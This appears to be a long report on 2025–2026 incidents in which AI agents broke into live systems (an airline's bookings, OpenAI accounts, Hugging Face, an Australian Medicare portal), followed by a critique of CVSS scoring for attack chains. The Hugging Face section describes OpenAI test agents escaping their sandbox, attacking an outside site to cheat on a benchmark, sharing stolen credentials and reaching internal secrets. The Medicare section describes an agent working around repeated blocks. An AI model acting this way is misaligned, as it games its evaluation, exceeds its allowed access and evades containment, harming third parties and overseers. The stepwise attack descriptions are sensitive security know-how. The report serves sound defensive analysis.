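By the autumn of 2026, AI agents had broken into live systems for security researchers and criminals, and also during tasks that nobody meant to involve a break-in. Both companies involved in the best-documented incident published technical accounts. For some of the others, the only public evidence is a short official statement or a post by the company that sells the agent.

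### An airline's bookings

Wiz, a cloud security company, runs an agent called the Red Agent, which looks for weaknesses in its customers' systems and on the public internet. One target was the booking system of an airline that Wiz doesn't name. According to Wiz's *The Red Agent POV*, the agent started with only the address of the airline's website, had no human help and took these steps:

1. It read the code that the website sends to every visitor's browser, and found the address of the booking API and the procedure for getting a token.
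2. It followed that procedure without logging in, and received a token meant for anonymous visitors who want to look at flight schedules.
3. It used the token to request the API's schema. The schema listed 514 queries, which normally read data, and 428 mutations, which normally change it, and the anonymous token worked for all of them.
4. It noticed an operation that returns a booking when given the booking's number. The airline numbered its bookings sequentially, so the agent guessed a number and received a stranger's full record.

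The agent then tried 20 consecutive numbers, and each one returned a different customer's booking. The whole search took 15 minutes.

The exposed bookings covered two years and included names, dates of birth, billing addresses, partly hidden card numbers and itineraries. The anonymous token also gave access to operations that could change a customer's contact details, cancel flights or issue refunds. Wiz doesn't report trying any of these on a real booking.

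This path is nearly the same as the one in the hypothetical appointment service, except that the outsider didn't have to open an account. The airline's server left out two checks. It ignored the token's scope, so a token for looking at timetables also opened bookings, and it didn't check whether the booking belonged to the requester. A scope check alone would have shut out anonymous visitors, but a registered customer might still have been able to read everyone's bookings. The missing object-level check was therefore serious on its own, while the readable schema and sequential numbers were minor faults that helped the agent find it and exploit it across many bookings.

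The agent did all the work in this chain, if Wiz's account is complete. But Wiz sells the agent, and nobody outside the company can verify the account without knowing which airline was involved. The claim that the entire database was open is based on about 21 bookings, though it is a reasonable inference if the server had no access checks at all. The agent took fifteen minutes in a search that succeeded. We can't tell how long it would need to get into a company chosen at random, because we don't know how many other sites it examined and found secure.

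Wiz found the fault and doesn't report whether the airline's monitoring detected anything. A few dozen valid requests would be easy to miss. Copying two years of bookings would take many more, and the airline would be more likely to notice if it tracked the number of requests.

A later post in Wiz's *The Red Agent POV* series describes a platform that sells business contact details. The platform's server relied on a value sent by the user's browser to decide whether to reveal the details. The agent changed that value from false to true and could then see contact details without paying. The same change would have worked on all of the platform's profiles, which number more than 600 million.

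One missing check was enough in this case, so it hardly counts as a chain. It also shows how far access can be from a completed theft. If each request returned one profile, copying 600 million at 50 a second would take

600,000,000 ÷ 50 = 12,000,000 seconds, or about 139 days.

### A route into OpenAI's private code

On 25 July 2026, three researchers at the security start-up Hacktron got into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there into the company's private code. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) identifies two critical vulnerabilities, one in a program that decodes images and one in OpenAI's login system.

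The route began at OpenAI's public user forum, which runs on Discourse. The forum passed some uploaded pictures, including those in the iPhone's usual format, to a decoding program with a known flaw. The researchers could take control of the forum's server by uploading a specially made picture. Members could sign in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts, and a fault in that sign-in system let the researchers use their control of the forum to get into ChatGPT accounts. At least one employee's account was connected to the company's code on GitHub through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

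To prove they had access without reading anything sensitive, the researchers told the employee's Codex to propose a harmless change to OpenAI's main internal code repository. A real attacker could have read the code. Such accounts can also be connected to email, Slack and shared files, so the attacker might have reached those too.

Two of the links were serious. Discourse rated the image flaw 8.8 out of 10 (Trent, *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, 2026). The flaw had been public since 19 May and a fixed version of the program existed, but Debian, the operating system underneath the forum, was still supplying the old one (KIberblick, *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto*, 2026). Somebody had set up the connection between the employee's account and the code on purpose, so it was not a flaw, and the same was true of the administrator rights in John Lambert's example.

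Anthropic's Claude played a narrower part in the break-in than many headlines suggested. The researchers first used Claude Opus 4.8 to write a program that exploited the image flaw, but couldn't get it to work reliably. On 24 July, Anthropic released Opus 5, which produced a working version within hours and then adapted it to the forum's type of machine. This account comes from 李's *用魔法打败魔法，OpenAI被Claude“黑了*, which also reports that the researchers took less than 72 hours to get from finding the flaw to reaching the code.

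Trent objects that people chose the target, found the weak image processing and saw what the sign-in fault made possible. On that account, the model completed one difficult step in an attack that people had designed. That is still a large contribution, because turning a memory error into a dependable exploit is slow, specialised work. But the case is weak evidence that agents can find a path between systems by themselves, and the airline case is much stronger evidence of that.

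The researchers reported the route through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which paid them $6,500. That same day, OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed its side. Hacktron claims that the image flaw also gave it a way into products from Slack, Meta, Zoom and others. According to 李, most of the published detail and confirmation concerns OpenAI.

### Criminals using agents

The largest reported theft among these cases was from the Mexican government. In February 2026, Gambit Security, an Israeli company, reported that an unknown attacker had used Claude to help break into several government agencies over about a month, beginning in December 2025. Gambit said the attacker took about 150 gigabytes of data, including documents connected to 195 million taxpayer records. A person directed Claude throughout by writing prompts. Anthropic banned the accounts involved, which supports the claim of misuse,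 but several agencies said they had found no sign of a breach. The evidence for the size of the theft therefore comes mainly from Gambit.

In September 2026, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, announced the first breach reported to it that the victim blamed on an autonomous AI agent. According to Markovic (2026), in *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*, the agent scanned generic files for weaknesses and then logged in. It searched the company's application until it found a flaw, which it used to alter personal data and access invoices.

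Those steps form a chain in the strict sense if the flaw could be exploited only after logging in. The agency hasn't published enough to judge how serious each link was. Readers can't tell from its public summary whether the attacker logged in with a stolen password or got in because of a missing check, which are different weaknesses. If the flaw let any logged-in user change other people's data, it was serious regardless of what the agent had found before.

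Francisco Pérez Bes, the agency's deputy director, warned that the information came from the victim's own notification and needed further analysis. This caution applies most to the claim that the agent acted alone, because a company usually sees only the requests that reach its servers, and a person with a good script can send requests as quickly as an agent can. The victim may have had better evidence, such as text that the agent left behind, but none is public. Markovic does not name the company or the model, or say how many people were affected.

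Pérez Bes also said that one notification couldn't establish a trend. Google's threat researchers provide some wider evidence, reporting that attackers were automating the search for vulnerabilities and the collection of credentials, with less human involvement than before. Both are parts of a chain, but an attacker can automate them without having an agent plan the whole chain.

### The Hugging Face breach

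In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could find and exploit software flaws, with the usual safeguards switched off. The agents escaped their isolated environment, then inferred that Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions to their test. Nobody had told them to attack the site. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage in which Hugging Face says it believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat.

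OpenAI later published a technical report that gives the main links in order:

1. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. It confirmed that they allowed uploads and shared them with agents in other test runs.
2. On 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a flaw in how Hugging Face processed such files. The processing server returned some of its own private files, including credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems.
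3. Agents found another flaw in the same processing that let them run their own programs on the server. They eventually did this on 41 production servers, meaning servers that the live website depended on.
4. From one of these servers, an agent gained full control of the underlying machine. An agent also found a credential for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, which are groups of machines that run programs together.
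5. The agents collected more credentials, for cloud accounts, private code, the company's messaging system and its VPN, a private connection to the internal network. The VPN credentials got them past the network protection around the code.

The agents took less than 13 hours to get from running a program on one server to having administrator-level access in several clusters.

The agents also needed somewhere to work from, and one found an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put online without a login. Modal told Axios that the application let anyone on the internet run code on the customer's rented machines, and that Modal's own platform was not compromised (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). OpenAI agrees that the application required no login. The agents used the application as a base for attacking another company, though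 the customer may have thought the missing login affected only a test application.

At least two links in the Hugging Face chain were serious. A server that runs outsiders' programs or reveals its credentials needs urgent repair, whatever else is wrong. Excess access made these faults more damaging, much as it did at Capital One.

The agents may not have needed the leaked user credentials, since anyone can open a Hugging Face account and publish a dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) starts the chain with the malicious dataset and doesn't mention the leaked credentials, while OpenAI's account starts with the credentials. Both accounts may be accurate, because the upload would have looked to Hugging Face as if it came from an ordinary user.

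One failed attempt shows how much the excess access mattered. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced the attack on a different server and obtained temporary credentials for the server's machine. These let the agent look up information about the machine and the program running on it, but the system denied its requests for wider information and stored secrets. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, carried out most of the successful steps and found credentials with wider permissions elsewhere.

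The agents did all the work of the intrusion, at a pace that a small team of people would struggle to match. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions over roughly four and a half days, or about 160 an hour. The agents shared what they found through a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. Like the external memory in the laboratory systems, the board preserved a credential after the agent that found it had stopped working. In one case, an agent in a separate test took a Hugging Face credential from the board and used it to obtain another set of credentials for cloud storage.

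#### The data the agents reached

The agents downloaded four private code repositories. They also took benchmark material, including a 16-megabyte private archive and a 731-megabyte file from a user's account. They encrypted the archive and put it in a public dataset, where they could collect it.

Hugging Face told its users that the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected to the test or its solutions, and no other customer content. The agents also read technical records of search queries. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets. One agent modified a private code repository and proposed merging the change, but the proposal was closed before it could affect the live website.

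This is a confirmed theft of private data, but a small one given how much the agents could reach. They held credentials for cloud accounts and internal messages, and could have searched both for personal data. Their narrow goal probably limited the damage more than a lack of time or access did. On the 200-megabit connection assumed for the appointment service, the 731-megabyte file would download in about half a minute.

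#### How the companies noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts and that connected several signals that might have looked unimportant separately. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day. The investigators also used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from the logs. Safeguards on commercial models blocked their requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

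When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alarm about agents in OpenAI's systems led to an investigation, and a day later OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, which helped connect the two cases.

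On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring picked up suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to the test but decided they didn't need to stop it. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI concedes that some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response.

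The agents were also active inside OpenAI, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says this activity didn't contribute to the Hugging Face breach and that no customer data was affected.

### The Medicare statistics portal

On 23 September 2026, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had gained "unauthorized access" to "non-public files" on a government website. The public can use the site to produce statistics about spending on medicines and the use of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Albanese said the agent had found a way around blocks that repeatedly stopped its requests, but he didn't explain how. Nothing published so far suggests that the agent reached any patient's records.

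Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, gives a much less dramatic explanation. His news organisation, The Record, examined old copies of the portal's code in an internet archive and found that the portal had required no login for more than a decade. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page, but also a guest mode that signed in any visitor automatically. The page's own code sent people who wanted Medicare statistics to the guest mode's address.

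The archived code might also explain the government's other complaints. It contained the server's internal file names and folder layout, which any visitor could read. The files that the agent reportedly wrote to the server may have been charts, because the portal had for years saved a temporary image whenever somebody requested a chart.

If this reconstruction is right, there was hardly a chain. The agent may have followed the instructions in the page's code to an endpoint that the server's operator had left open to guests. That misconfiguration would explain how the agent reached data that the government considered private. The operator would have prevented this by turning off guest access or by keeping non-public files off a server that guests could use.

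The archived script that Martin cites, however, is from April 2025, about a year before the agent's visit, so the site may have changed in between. An archive also can't show which requests the server refused. If the server repeatedly blocked the agent and the agent kept looking for another way in, the agent behaved badly even if the way it found took no skill. Whether the access was unauthorized depends on both what the operator had forbidden and what the server permitted.

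The agent's activity logs would probably settle much of this, but neither the government nor OpenAI has released them. OpenAI said only that its models "took actions we did not intend".

The evidence that agents were behind the attacks is stronger for some other sites. Transluce found traces of attacks on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a university library in New Mexico and the statistics site Data USA in May and June 2026. The agents used recognised attack techniques, but the traces don't show that any of them got in or combined several weaknesses.

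### Data taken and data within reach

Reports of these incidents often give the amount of data an agent could have reached, which in most cases is far more than anyone is known to have read or copied.

| Case | Known to have been read, copied or changed | Within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | About 21 bookings | Two years of bookings, with the power to change them |
| OpenAI accounts | Several employees' accounts; one harmless proposed change to the code | Private code and other connected services |
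| Mexican agencies | About 150 gigabytes, according to Gambit; several agencies found no breach | Unclear |
| Spanish company | Some invoices; altered personal data | Unclear |
| Hugging Face | Four private code repositories, benchmark files and some internal data | Cloud accounts, several clusters and internal messages |
| Medicare portal | Files that the government calls non-public | Unclear |

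No case here combines an agent that found the path by itself, faults that were individually minor, and a confirmed theft of a large store of personal data. Only the Mexican case involves a reported theft of personal data on the scale of Optus or Capital One, and a person directed it. In the airline case, an agent's own search reached a large store of personal data, but Wiz stopped after a small sample. At Hugging Face, agents built the chain and copied private data, but they were looking for test solutions rather than customer records.

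That gap offers only limited reassurance, because researchers stop early on purpose and the Hugging Face agents had no use for customer records. A criminal who found the same path at the airline would have had reason to continue, and the requests for the thousandth booking would look like those for the first 20.

#### What stays unpublished

Security companies have more reason to publish quick successes than long searches that found nothing, so the published cases don't show what share of companies an agent could break into or what an attempt costs on average. Agents would probably look less reliable if every attempt were published.

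The reported number of incidents may be too low, because a company can report only the breaches it notices and may not be able to tell that an agent was responsible. Hugging Face recognised an automated campaign from a pattern across thousands of actions, but it needed OpenAI's help to learn which models had carried it out. A slower agent that used valid credentials and copied one record at a time could look like an ordinary customer.

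Even the detailed accounts come from organisations with something to lose. OpenAI wrote its technical report after causing the breach, and the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed the company that same week. The report identifies one affected company only as "Organization 1". However, OpenAI brought in two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the models' behaviour, and they plan to publish their own findings. Hugging Face's separate reconstruction supports the main facts, which makes this case much more reliable than one described only by the agent's owner.

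More cases are likely to come out. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed break-ins by their models during testing, and Anthropic's involved three organisations. OpenAI told The Record that much of the activity Transluce found overlapped with cases it was already investigating. OpenAI expected its review to take months because it had to verify each case, and it was dealing with the most serious ones first.

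## Why scoring each weakness separately misses the chain

Most companies have more weaknesses than they can fix at once, so they start with the most severe. The industry standard for rating severity, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), scores each weakness separately from 0 to 10. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 people who use CVSS at work and found that 59% used it to decide what to fix first. Ranking by score can put every weakness in a serious chain near the bottom of the list, because each one may score low on its own.

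### How CVSS builds a score

FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports computer security response teams, maintains CVSS. Version 3.1, from 2019, uses a formula that anyone can work through by hand. An analyst first picks a value for each of eight metrics. Four of them describe how easily an attacker can exploit the weakness:

- whether the attack works over a network (attack vector, AV)
- whether it depends on conditions the attacker can't control (attack complexity, AC)
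- what access the attacker must already have (privileges required, PR)
- whether somebody else has to do something, such as open a file (user interaction, UI)

Three more describe the harm to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), each rated none, low or high. The last metric, scope, records whether the harm reaches a system under separate security control. If it doesn't, the formula is:

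Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Base score = Exploitability + Impact, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

If the impact is zero, the whole score is zero. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 count as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 9.0 or more as critical.

A group of specialists sorted real vulnerabilities into severity levels, and FIRST then worked with the consultancy Deloitte to adjust the formula until it roughly matched their ranking. The formula's constants therefore don't measure how often attacks happen, so adding the scores of two weaknesses has no meaning.

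### The appointment service, scored fault by fault

Anyone on the internet can access the public schema at the hypothetical appointment service without a login or special conditions. The values are 0.85 for a network attack, 0.77 for low complexity, 0.85 for no privileges and 0.85 for no user interaction. If the analyst decides that the schema leaks a little restricted information, the confidentiality harm is low and counts as 0.22.

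8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

6.42 × 0.22 = 1.412

3.887 + 1.412 = 5.299, which rounds up to 5.3

The storage system also needs no login, but an outsider can't open a file without a link. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* gives the need to collect shared secrets as an example of high attack complexity, and a link works much like a shared secret. High complexity lowers the attack complexity value from 0.77 to 0.44 and changes no other input, so exploitability falls to 2.221 and the score to 3.7.

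An outsider who follows the whole path starts without an account and ends up with every document. Confidentiality harm is now high, which counts as 0.56:

6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

3.887 + 3.595 = 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5

The same formula gives scores for the other two faults.

| What the analyst scores | Main choices | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public schema | No login; leaks a little | 5.3 | Medium |
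| Documents numbered in order | Leaks nothing restricted | 0.0 | None |
| No check on whose record the request is for | Needs an ordinary account; leaks a little | 4.3 | Medium |
| Storage that accepts any holder of a link | No login, but needs a link; leaks a little | 3.7 | Low |
| The whole path | No login beforehand; leaks everything | 7.5 | High |

A company that fixes only high and critical findings would leave all four faults in place. Analysts could disagree about some of these choices. An analyst who tried several document numbers might rate the missing check's harm as high, but the score would still be only 6.5 because the attacker needs an account. An analyst who treated that account as a requirement for the whole path would score the path 6.5 too, making the theft of two million medical documents a medium finding. A score of 7.5 fits FIRST's wording better, since the outsider has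 no access before the attack begins.

The document numbering scores zero, but it raises the score of the missing check, which is another team's finding. If the documents had random identifiers, the analyst would probably rate the missing check's attack complexity as high, and its score would fall from 4.3 to 3.1.

The rules also give little weight to weaknesses that only provide information. FIRST asks analysts to assume that the attacker has already found the weakness and knows in general how the target is set up. This keeps analysts from lowering a score because few people know about the weakness. But a public schema provides only information, so an analyst could reasonably score it zero instead of 5.3.

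### No term for the number of records

A leak of two million documents scores 2.2 points higher under CVSS than a small leak. FIRST defines high confidentiality harm as the loss of everything in the affected system, or of some information whose disclosure has a direct and serious impact. No rating is higher, so the score would be the same if the store held two hundred documents. FIRST's specification also lists the number of customers and the financial losses from a breach among the factors "outside the scope of CVSS".

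Under CVSS version 3.1, a fault that only lets an attacker read data can't have a base score above 7.5, or 8.6 if the harm reaches a separately controlled system. A critical rating starts at 9.0, so such a fault can't be rated critical even if it exposes every record a company holds. A fault that gives an outsider full control of one unimportant server can score 9.8.

A company can adjust the base score with optional environmental metrics. If the appointment service rates confidentiality as especially important, the formula multiplies 0.56 by 1.5, and the score for the whole path rises to 9.3. That adjustment would be sensible, but somebody has to score the path first. The same adjustment to the separate faults gives 6.1 for the schema, 5.0 for the missing check and 4.4 for the storage, so none reaches the high band. Only 55% of the assessors surveyed by Wunder and colleagues used any of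 the optional scores at work.

### What version 4.0 changed

The current version replaces the formula with a ranking by experts. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* explains that FIRST sorted the about 15 million possible combinations of values into 270 groups. Experts compared the groups in pairs, and a method used to rank chess players turned those comparisons into a ranking.

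Two changes in version 4.0 are relevant to chains. The new "attack requirements" metric records whether an attack depends on particular conditions in the vulnerable system, which version 3.1 combined with the difficulty of getting past defences. Version 4.0 also replaces scope with separate ratings for harm to the vulnerable system and to any system beyond it. An analyst could use these ratings to record that the missing check in the document service leads to a loss from the storage system.

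In version 4.0, an analyst can state more clearly that a precondition exists, but the score still doesn't record which other finding satisfies it. Confidentiality harm keeps its three values, so the number of records still makes no difference. The new supplemental metrics, such as whether an attacker can automate the attack, don't change the score.

FIRST has warned in both versions that a base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. Much of the trouble comes from companies that rely on it alone anyway.

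### FIRST's advice on scoring a chain

CVSS has a provision for chains, which FIRST (2019) describes in the version 3.1 user guide as guidance for analysts and "not a formal metric". Version 4.0 keeps it almost unchanged. The analyst lists each weakness with its score, then gives the chain its own score, combining the easiest conditions for exploiting any of the links with the worst harm from any of them.

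In FIRST's example, weakness A gives full control of a machine, but only to someone who already has an account on it. Weakness B lets a remote attacker run programs there with limited effects, if a user does something to help. An attacker can use B to get the access that A requires. Under the CVSS version 3.1 formula, A scores 7.8, B scores 6.3 and the chain scores 8.8.

This method works well when one link is serious but hard to reach, as at McHire, where a weak password exposed a missing check to the whole internet. It works badly for the appointment service if the analyst has rated every fault as a small leak. The worst harm of any link is then low, and combining it with the easiest conditions gives 5.3, the same score as the schema alone. To get 7.5, the analyst has to rate the harm again after recognizing that an outsider can repeat a small leak for every document.

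The larger obstacle is that someone must find the chain before it can be scored. FIRST makes the analyst responsible for identifying which weaknesses combine. But a product's vendor usually publishes its base scores, and the vendor can't see what else a customer runs. At the appointment service, the analyst would need reports from three teams and a reason to read them together. Half of the assessments in Wunder and colleagues' survey took about five minutes or less, and around 30% of the assessors had never read the CVSS documentation, so probably few of them use its guidance on chaining.

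FIRST's guidance also discourages analysts from considering later steps in an attack. Suppose a web server reveals its administrator's password to anyone who sends a certain request. FIRST scores this at 7.5, for the loss of confidentiality alone, because the analyst doesn't know whether the attacker can reach anywhere to use the password. In the SRLabs test, an error report revealed such a password, and the control panel that accepted it was on the public internet.

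This rule keeps scores useful for comparison. If analysts could assume any further step they could imagine, they would score almost every leak as total control. But the next step in a chain often depends on details of one company's network, which a general score can't include.

### Faults that only assist an attack

Some findings do no damage by themselves and only make another attack easier. Wunder and colleagues call these security deficiencies and included two in their winter 2020–21 survey. One was a web server that reveals its product name and version, which helps an attacker look up known flaws. The other was the absence of a setting that makes it harder for malicious code in a web page to steal a user's login session.

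Under the CVSS rules, a weakness that causes no loss scores zero, but few assessors followed this rule. Only 9.2% gave the server announcement no severity, and most rated it medium. For the missing setting, 7.1% chose no severity, and the ratings varied more than for any other weakness in the survey.

The comments suggest that some assessors decided on a score before choosing the ratings. To lower the score, one falsely marked the attack as requiring physical access to the machine. Another thought rating confidentiality harm as "none" would be accurate but objected to the resulting score of zero.

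Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same weaknesses again, and 68% of them changed their severity rating for at least one. For the missing setting, 15 of 27 changed their rating, 8 downwards and 7 upwards. The participants were volunteers, and the survey covered only two faults of this type, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere. But a fault's place in a queue depends partly on who scored it and when.

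Wunder and colleagues worry mainly that assessors rate these faults too high, which draws attention away from urgent vulnerabilities. For chains, neither the official score of zero nor the customary medium rating is satisfactory, because the right rating depends on another finding, and assessors had nowhere to enter one. For example, a server's version number is valuable to an attacker if the software has a known flaw, but useless if it is up to date.

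### Scores that depend on a catalogue number

Unlike CVSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a catalogued flaw in the next 30 days. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025) explains that EPSS learns from descriptions of flaws, their age and reports of attacks, and that its estimates change daily. EPSS is useful because attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws. But it gives each flaw one worldwide estimate, and Goldberg and Engelberg note that it excludes the details of any particular installation by design.

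CISA also keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), which lists flaws that attackers have definitely used. US federal agencies usually have two or three weeks to fix a newly listed flaw. The catalogue is reliable, but a flaw appears in it only after an attack.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of a formula. An analyst answers a series of questions, including how exposed the system is where the organisation has installed it, and the answers determine the flaw's priority, so the same flaw can get different priorities in two companies. Shimizu and Hashimoto point out that analysts must assess each flaw by hand, which is slow for an organisation with thousands of them. The analyst also still considers one flaw at a time, and must already know that a neighbouring weakness makes it more exposed.

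EPSS and KEV also cover only vulnerabilities with CVE numbers, which most misconfigurations never receive. None of the four faults at the appointment service would have an EPSS estimate or a KEV entry, even if an outsider could easily exploit them.

Even flaws with CVE numbers now get less attention from NIST, which runs the US National Vulnerability Database. NIST used to add severity scores and product details to the entries, a process it calls enrichment. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has automatically enriched only flaws in the KEV catalogue, in software that the federal government uses, and in software that a presidential order defines as critical.

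The rest stay in the database without automatic enrichment. NIST (2026) also decided to move its backlog of entries from before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", although flaws already in the KEV catalogue are exempt, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). NIST no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the flaw has supplied one. Many of those organisations are software makers, so customers may have only the maker's score for a flaw in its own product.

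This change makes the scores less complete for software flaws that might connect to misconfigurations, though it doesn't affect misconfigurations that were never in the database. A company that sorts its findings by NIST's score now has to decide where to rank flaws that have no score, and an unscored flaw in an obscure product could make a harmless-looking setting dangerous.

### When an agent checked the surroundings

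Cloud security products usually assign their own severity to each finding, including misconfigurations without a CVE number. In October 2026, Goldberg and Engelberg of Sola Security published a study of how well those ratings fit real companies. The 599 rules they studied, from two commercial products, had produced 99,073 findings. Each rule assigned the same severity to all its findings, whatever system it had flagged.

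An AI agent then reconsidered 9,967 findings that the products had rated high in eight companies' live environments. For each finding, the agent formed a theory of how an attacker would exploit the fault. It gathered evidence about the flagged system, connected systems and anything other security products had reported, then kept or changed the severity rating.

The agent changed 75.1% of the ratings. It lowered 58.5% and raised 16.6%, which is about 1,650 findings. For 4,772 of the findings it changed, the deciding fact was one that a live cloud system could confirm, and these facts fell into six patterns:

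| Deciding fact | Share of these findings | Usual change |
|---|---|---|
| The flagged item was attached to nothing | 32.3% | Down |
| Nobody could reach it from the internet | 25.4% | Down |
| The public really could reach it | 19.4% | Up |
| No live service was running behind it | 12.4% | Down |
| It accepted only specific sources | 7.5% | Down |
| A block on the whole account cancelled the fault | 3.0% | Down |

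*Most high-severity cloud security findings are downgraded* (Markovic, 2026) describes a rule about firewall settings that shows why a fixed severity fails. The agent lowered the rating where the settings protected only internal systems and raised it where there was a route from the internet. For 62 of 138 rules, the agent raised the ratings of some findings and lowered others, and for 57 of those rules it did both within a single company. No single severity would be right for all of such a rule's findings, so the products' makers couldn't fix this by choosing a better one.

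Among the changed findings whose investigation the researchers could trace, the deciding evidence came from outside the flagged item in 49.0% of cases (29.8% from connected systems and 19.2% from another product's data). A reviewer who looked only at the flagged item would have missed that evidence. This is the strongest evidence here that the severity of a cloud finding often depends on the systems and data around it.

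Goldberg and Engelberg also checked the agent's facts against the live systems. The deciding fact was correct in 99.4% of the cases this method could settle. If every unchecked case were wrong, the figure would be 81.8%. They tested findings from only one of the two products, and they checked facts such as "no service is running", not whether those facts justified a grade of "medium". They also had no record of later attacks, so they couldn't show that attackers were more likely to exploit the findings the agent had raised.

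The large share of lowered ratings partly reflects the agent's instructions. The agent could lower a rating after finding one relevant protection, but to raise one it needed evidence that the fault was worse than usual and had to check for firewalls and other protections. Goldberg and Engelberg's employer also sells security products, so they have a commercial interest in showing that fixed ratings are inadequate.

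The study's main limitation for chains is that the agent examined only findings initially rated high, so the results can't show how many medium or low findings deserve more attention. The 16.6% that the agent raised were already near the top of the queue. The agent could also raise a rating by only one level, so under the same rules a low finding that completed a path to two million documents would become medium.

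### The dispute over minor findings

Many professional testers believe that low-priority findings hide serious risks. In *Vulnerability Prioritization Is Broken*, Stephens describes a test in which he found three faults in one afternoon. The first, which he rated medium, let him make a web application send requests to internal addresses. The second, rated low, revealed the names of internal machines. The third, recorded only for information, was a cloud account with too many permissions. Together they gave him credentials for the company's cloud systems, so he reported them as a single critical finding.

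Stephens thinks that CVSS describes individual vulnerabilities well but shouldn't be used as a work queue. He argues that such queues were tolerable while chaining took an expert's time, but that with AI it now takes little effort. His example is one tester's recollection, but it is closer to a chain of minor faults than any of the famous leaks, although excess permissions like those in his example also determined how much the intruder could take from Capital One. Stephens runs a security consultancy and was writing for HackerOne, which sells help with sorting findings.

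The opposing argument is that most minor findings don't help an attacker reach a goal. In Ammann and colleagues' small network, most of the possible attack steps weren't part of any chain that reached the goal. Goldberg and Engelberg's agent lowered the ratings of more than half of the findings that products had rated high, and minor findings are unlikely to be more dangerous on average than those. Goldberg and Engelberg also cite a study of 60 software projects, in which as many as 73.3% of the projects using outdated components weren't exposed to the components' flaws.

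Treating every minor finding as urgent would take a lot of staff time and delay work on the serious ones. Suppose a company has 9,000 minor findings and 1% belong to a dangerous path. If checking each one took an hour, finding those 90 would take one person about five working years.

Shimizu and Hashimoto filtered 28,377 catalogued flaws, keeping only those that scored at least 7.0 in CVSS and were either in KEV or had an EPSS estimate of at least 8.8%. This cut the urgent workload by about 95% and still covered 85.6% of the flaws that security companies had reported as exploited, which is a good tradeoff for a team that can't keep up.

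It is a poor test of whether minor findings matter, though, because the filter removes them by definition. All four faults at the appointment service would fail both criteria, since none has a CVE number or reaches a score of 7.0.

Most minor findings are probably harmless, but a few may still open a path to a company's most valuable data. A low score doesn't help the company tell which ones do. Raising all the scores wouldn't help either, because the findings would still rank in much the same order.

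Evidence that attackers ignore most flaws also comes largely from a period when human attackers had to choose their targets carefully. For example, a record of the Uber thieves' attacks would have made the working passwords they never used look safe. As agents reduce the effort of following up minor findings, past attacks become a weaker guide to which findings a company can safely leave unfixed.

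## How chaining risk can be measured

To rank whole paths instead of single findings, a company needs a measure that covers every link and how the links depend on one another. *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Singhal and Ou, 2011) calls this a cumulative metric, unlike a component metric such as a CVSS score. Researchers have proposed many cumulative metrics, and some give misleading results even on small examples.

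### Counting steps and paths

The simplest measure is the length of the shortest path, meaning the fewest steps an attacker would need to reach the data from the outside. It requires a finished attack graph but no probabilities or severity scores.

Singhal and Ou describe a small network in which someone at a workstation wants full control of a database server. The three possible routes take three, four and five steps, so the shortest path length is 3. *Composite Metrics for Network Security Analysis* (2020) suggests that an administrator could start by patching the weaknesses along the shortest path. If the administrator blocked only the first step of that path, the two longer routes would stay open and the shortest path length would rise to 4.

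Counting the paths takes the other routes into account. Another option is to average their lengths, which gives 4 here, but the average can be misleading. If someone accidentally opened a fourth route with eight steps, the average would rise to 5 and the network would look safer, even though the attacker had gained another way in. In *k-Zero Day Safety*, Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2013) also object that these early measures generally don't account for how severe each weakness is or how likely an attacker is to exploit it.

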